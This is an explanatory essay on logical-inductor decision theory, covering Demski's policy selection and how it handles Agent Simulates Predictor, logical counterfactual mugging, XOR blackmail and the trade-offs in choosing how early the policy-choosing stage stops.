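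In the older versions, the predictor has less time than the agent but stronger axioms, which let her prove what the agent will do. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, points out that with logical inductors the two need to differ only in time, since an inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust stronger axioms anyway. His agent uses the prices from day n, while his predictor uses the prices from an earlier day, g(n), and fills the box if those prices make one-boxing likely enough.

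With the usual payoffs, an agent that has computed the prediction faces one of these two rows:

| What the agent has computed | Take box B only | Take both boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She predicted one-boxing, so B is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She predicted two-boxing, so B is empty | $0 | $1,000 |

The agent takes both boxes in either case. The predictor has no time to follow the agent's whole calculation, but she only has to recognise that it will take both boxes whatever it finds. Over a long series of such games, her prices will come to reflect this, so she leaves the $1,000,000 box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that knew its choice and the prediction were linked, but hadn't worked out the prediction, would have taken one box and could have got $1,000,000.

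The agent that thinks for longer does not believe anything false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, roughly, a logical inductor trusts its future beliefs. If it learned that it would later give a sentence a probability of at least 95%, it would give that sentence at least 95% now. So an agent could fully trust its later beliefs and still prefer not to act on them, because acting on them will cost it $999,000.

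Ordinary updateless choice doesn't solve this problem. In the transparent game, it lets the agent ignore what it sees, but here the agent learns what is in the box by thinking, without any change in its input. Dai's agent compares its possible outputs using everything its mathematical intuition can work out, which may include the prediction. To ignore the prediction, it would have to be *logically updateless*, choosing by the probabilities it held before it learned certain logical facts.

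### Too early or too late

Such an agent has to decide which of its earlier probabilities to use. Suppose that it continues until it is nearly sure of the prediction. Let b be its probability that the box is full and a its probability of taking one box. The probability that both are true is at most b, so

P(full, if the agent takes one box) ≤ b/a

If a is 0.5 and b is 0.0001, this is at most 0.0002. One-boxing is then worth at most $200, and two-boxing is worth at least $1,000. A similar calculation shows that two-boxing is also worth more when the agent is nearly sure that the box is full. The correlation may have been very strong earlier, but it disappears once the agent knows the prediction. The only exception is an agent that is also nearly sure of its own action. Its choice then depends on the ratio of two tiny numbers, and the theorems don't guarantee anything about that ratio.

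Stopping early has the opposite problem, because the agent may not have noticed that the prediction has anything to do with its choice. These invented figures show three stages in the reasoning of one agent:

| Stage | P(full, if one box) | P(full, if both) | Value of one box | Value of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has not found the link | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Has found the link but not the prediction | 0.95 | 0.05 | $950,000 | $51,000 |
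| Has computed that B is empty | 0 | 0 | $0 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box only if it chooses in the middle stage, when it has discovered the link between its choice and the prediction but doesn't yet know the prediction. If the link is harder to discover than the prediction, there is no such stage.

Demski's 2020 objection to Taylor applies here, since the agent needs logical reasoning to find out which programs produce which behaviour. It can't reason about programs in general and leave out the prediction, because the prediction is also a program's output. It needs a way to learn that Omega's program tracks S without learning what Omega's program returns.

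In a comment on Demski's 2017 post, Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent could look for such problems at the beginning and decide what to do as soon as it finds one. Demski replied that this wouldn't work, because the agent's first beliefs would not be good enough to recognise the problems or decide how to handle them.

### Letting an early stage choose the policy

Demski's own proposal divides the work between two stages of the same inductor. The later stage runs until day n, as before. The early stage stops on day f(n), where f grows much more slowly than n. His example is f(n) = log n. With base-2 logarithms, if the later stage runs for a million days, the early one runs for about 20.

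The early stage does not choose an action. It chooses a policy, which in this case is a program that takes all the prices from day n as its input and returns an action. The procedure is:

1. Run the inductor until day f(n).
2. Use the prices from that day to estimate the expected utility of adopting each policy on a list.
3. Select the policy with the highest estimate, or occasionally one at random.
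4. Run the inductor until day n, give its prices to the selected policy, and take the action it returns.

In symbols, the agent usually selects the policy p that maximises

E(U | the agent's policy is p)

where E is the expectation on day f(n). (There is one complication. The early market may not yet trade sentences that mention a number as large as n, so the agent averages over all the problems that have the same early stage.)

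Demski compares this to the observation counterfactuals in the happy dance problem. The later prices take the place of M, and the policy specifies how the agent would respond to any prices it might see. The agent can still use the later stage's knowledge when that helps. One possible policy is to take whichever action has the higher expected utility on day n.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, that policy takes both boxes and gets $1,000, while the policy "take one box, whatever the prices are on day n" gets $1,000,000. The early stage can distinguish these payoffs if it has learned that the predictor responds to its policy but has not worked out her prediction. The predictor also needs enough time to work out which policy the early stage selects. Demski therefore requires f(n) to be sufficiently small compared with g(n), which is smaller than n.

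The best policy depends on the predictor's rule. If she fills the box whenever she thinks one-boxing is at least 95% likely, the agent can take both boxes slightly less than 5% of the time, which earns it almost $50 more on average. If the amount she puts in the box is proportional to her confidence, the agent should always take one box.

The random selections in step 3 give the agent experience of every policy. Because the agent is a deterministic program, it can't choose truly at random, but it can use a sentence about its own price, such as "the price of this sentence on day f(n) is below one cent". Traders would buy this sentence if its price were clearly below one cent, since it would then be true, and sell it if the price were clearly above, since it would then be false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of such sentences approaches one cent, and that no efficient trader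 can tell which side it will fall on. If the proportion of true sentences settles, it settles at 1%, so an agent that explores when the sentence is true explores about 1% of the time, and its early stage can't predict when.

A predictor who runs for longer than the early stage, though, can check the price, see that the agent has selected a two-boxing policy at random, and leave the box empty. The agent then learns what happens to agents with that policy, so it doesn't conclude that it could get $1,001,000.

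The list of policies has to grow slowly as n increases. If it grew too fast, the policy with the highest estimate would tend to be one the market had overrated. With a shorter list, a trader has time to find the policies near the top and bet against them, which corrects the estimates. *Predictable Exploration*, an earlier essay, suggests keeping the policies simple and basing them on a few key beliefs, but it leaves open what counts as a sensible choice of policies.

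### Other problems

Policy selection also handles counterfactual mugging with a *logical coin*, which replaces the coin toss with a mathematical fact, such as whether some distant digit of π is even. Omega asks for the $100 if the digit is even. While the digit is too hard to compute, the market gives each possibility a probability of about one half, so paying is the better policy, as with an ordinary coin. Once the agent works out that the digit is even, paying just costs it $100. So the agent pays if the early stage chooses the policy before it can compute the digit.

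In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent learns to take the $10 because exploration gives it experience of taking each bill. An agent that never tried the $10 could keep believing it was worthless.

*XOR blackmail* tests whether the agent can ignore a misleading correlation. A predictor sends a letter demanding money if exactly one of these is true: a disaster is going to happen, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance of happening and would cost $1,000,000, and the letter demands $1,000. An agent that has received the letter may reason that if it pays, the disaster won't happen. But its policy has no effect on the disaster. If it would pay, it gets the letter whenever there is no disaster, so it loses an average of $990 in payments and $10,000 from disasters. If it would refuse, it loses only the $10,000. The early stage compares the policies this way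 and chooses to refuse.

Demski's flower example is harder. A designer examines an agent's code and runs the agent only if it will plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather plant them than not exist. The early stage will choose to plant them if it doesn't yet know whether the agent exists. However, it would be natural to give an agent axioms about itself, or sensory data, from which it could immediately infer that it exists. It would then see no reason to plant the flowers. Stopping early doesn't guarantee that the early stage won't already know the agent exists.

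The outcome is also uncertain when two such agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Demski thinks each might cooperate with slightly higher probability than it expects from the other, which would push both toward cooperation. But this isn't stable, because each would gain by cooperating slightly less often than the other. The results could also change dramatically if the agents' early stages differ.

The method fails on Troll Bridge, since an early stage that keeps getting later will eventually find the proof that crossing is bad. (Paul Christiano doubted this argument, and Demski agreed that it needed a more thorough check.)

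### How early should the early stage be?

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because everything depends on the choice of f, and he has no principled way to choose it. The early stage has to be late enough for its beliefs to be sensible, but early enough that they don't include facts the agent would do better to ignore.

No choice of f works against every predictor. Suppose f(n) is log n and the predictor runs only until day log log n. The early stage can then compute her prediction, so it treats the prediction as settled and selects a policy of taking both boxes. A slower-growing f would fix this case, but another predictor could always stop even earlier. The agent would also have to wait longer to get reasonable beliefs. If the later stage runs for a million days, an early stage that runs until day log log n has only about four days to learn how programs work.

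Demski accepts that this is a real trade-off. When the digit in counterfactual mugging is easy to compute, an agent will pay only if it chooses its policy while still taking some very strange possibilities seriously.

The choice of f also affects what it means to suppose that S returns a different output. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski argues that conditioning on a policy is the only tool the agent has, and that the answer depends on how long the agent has reasoned before conditioning. None of the resulting answers stands out as correct. In the three-stage example, supposing that the agent takes one box instead of two doesn't change the probability of a full box at the first stage, raises it by 0.9 at the second, and doesn't change it at the third. This is awkward for Dai's conjecture that an agent could condition on S('M')='H' like any other logical statement. The agent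 can do so, but the theory doesn't specify how long it should reason first.

The early stage also commits the agent to its policy. If the agent later thinks of a better one, it can switch only if the original policy allows it. Demski would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without undermining its earlier choices, and he doubts this method will lead to one.

Years later, Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could choose f by adding another level. A still earlier stage, on day f(f(n)), would decide how the early stage should choose the policy. Demski thought it would be better to find a way to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore. He worried that an agent might give up control to beings we don't think exist if it ignores too much, or miss opportunities to cooperate with others who reason as it does if it ignores too little.

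Martín Soto replied that extra levels don't remove the trade-off. They give the agent more protection from facts it would be better off not using, but they also leave the first decision to a stage that knows even less. Soto considers the general problem unsolvable because an agent can know which facts to ignore only if it has already thought about them, which is too late, or if it was lucky enough to start with the right beliefs.

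Soto's argument rules out a method that works for every agent in every situation, but a designer can still make a good choice for a particular one. A designer who knows roughly how much computing time the predictor has can set the early stage to stop well before that. The agent will then take one box if it finds the link in time, but this depends on the designer knowing something about the predictor that the agent's own inductor could not safely have worked out.
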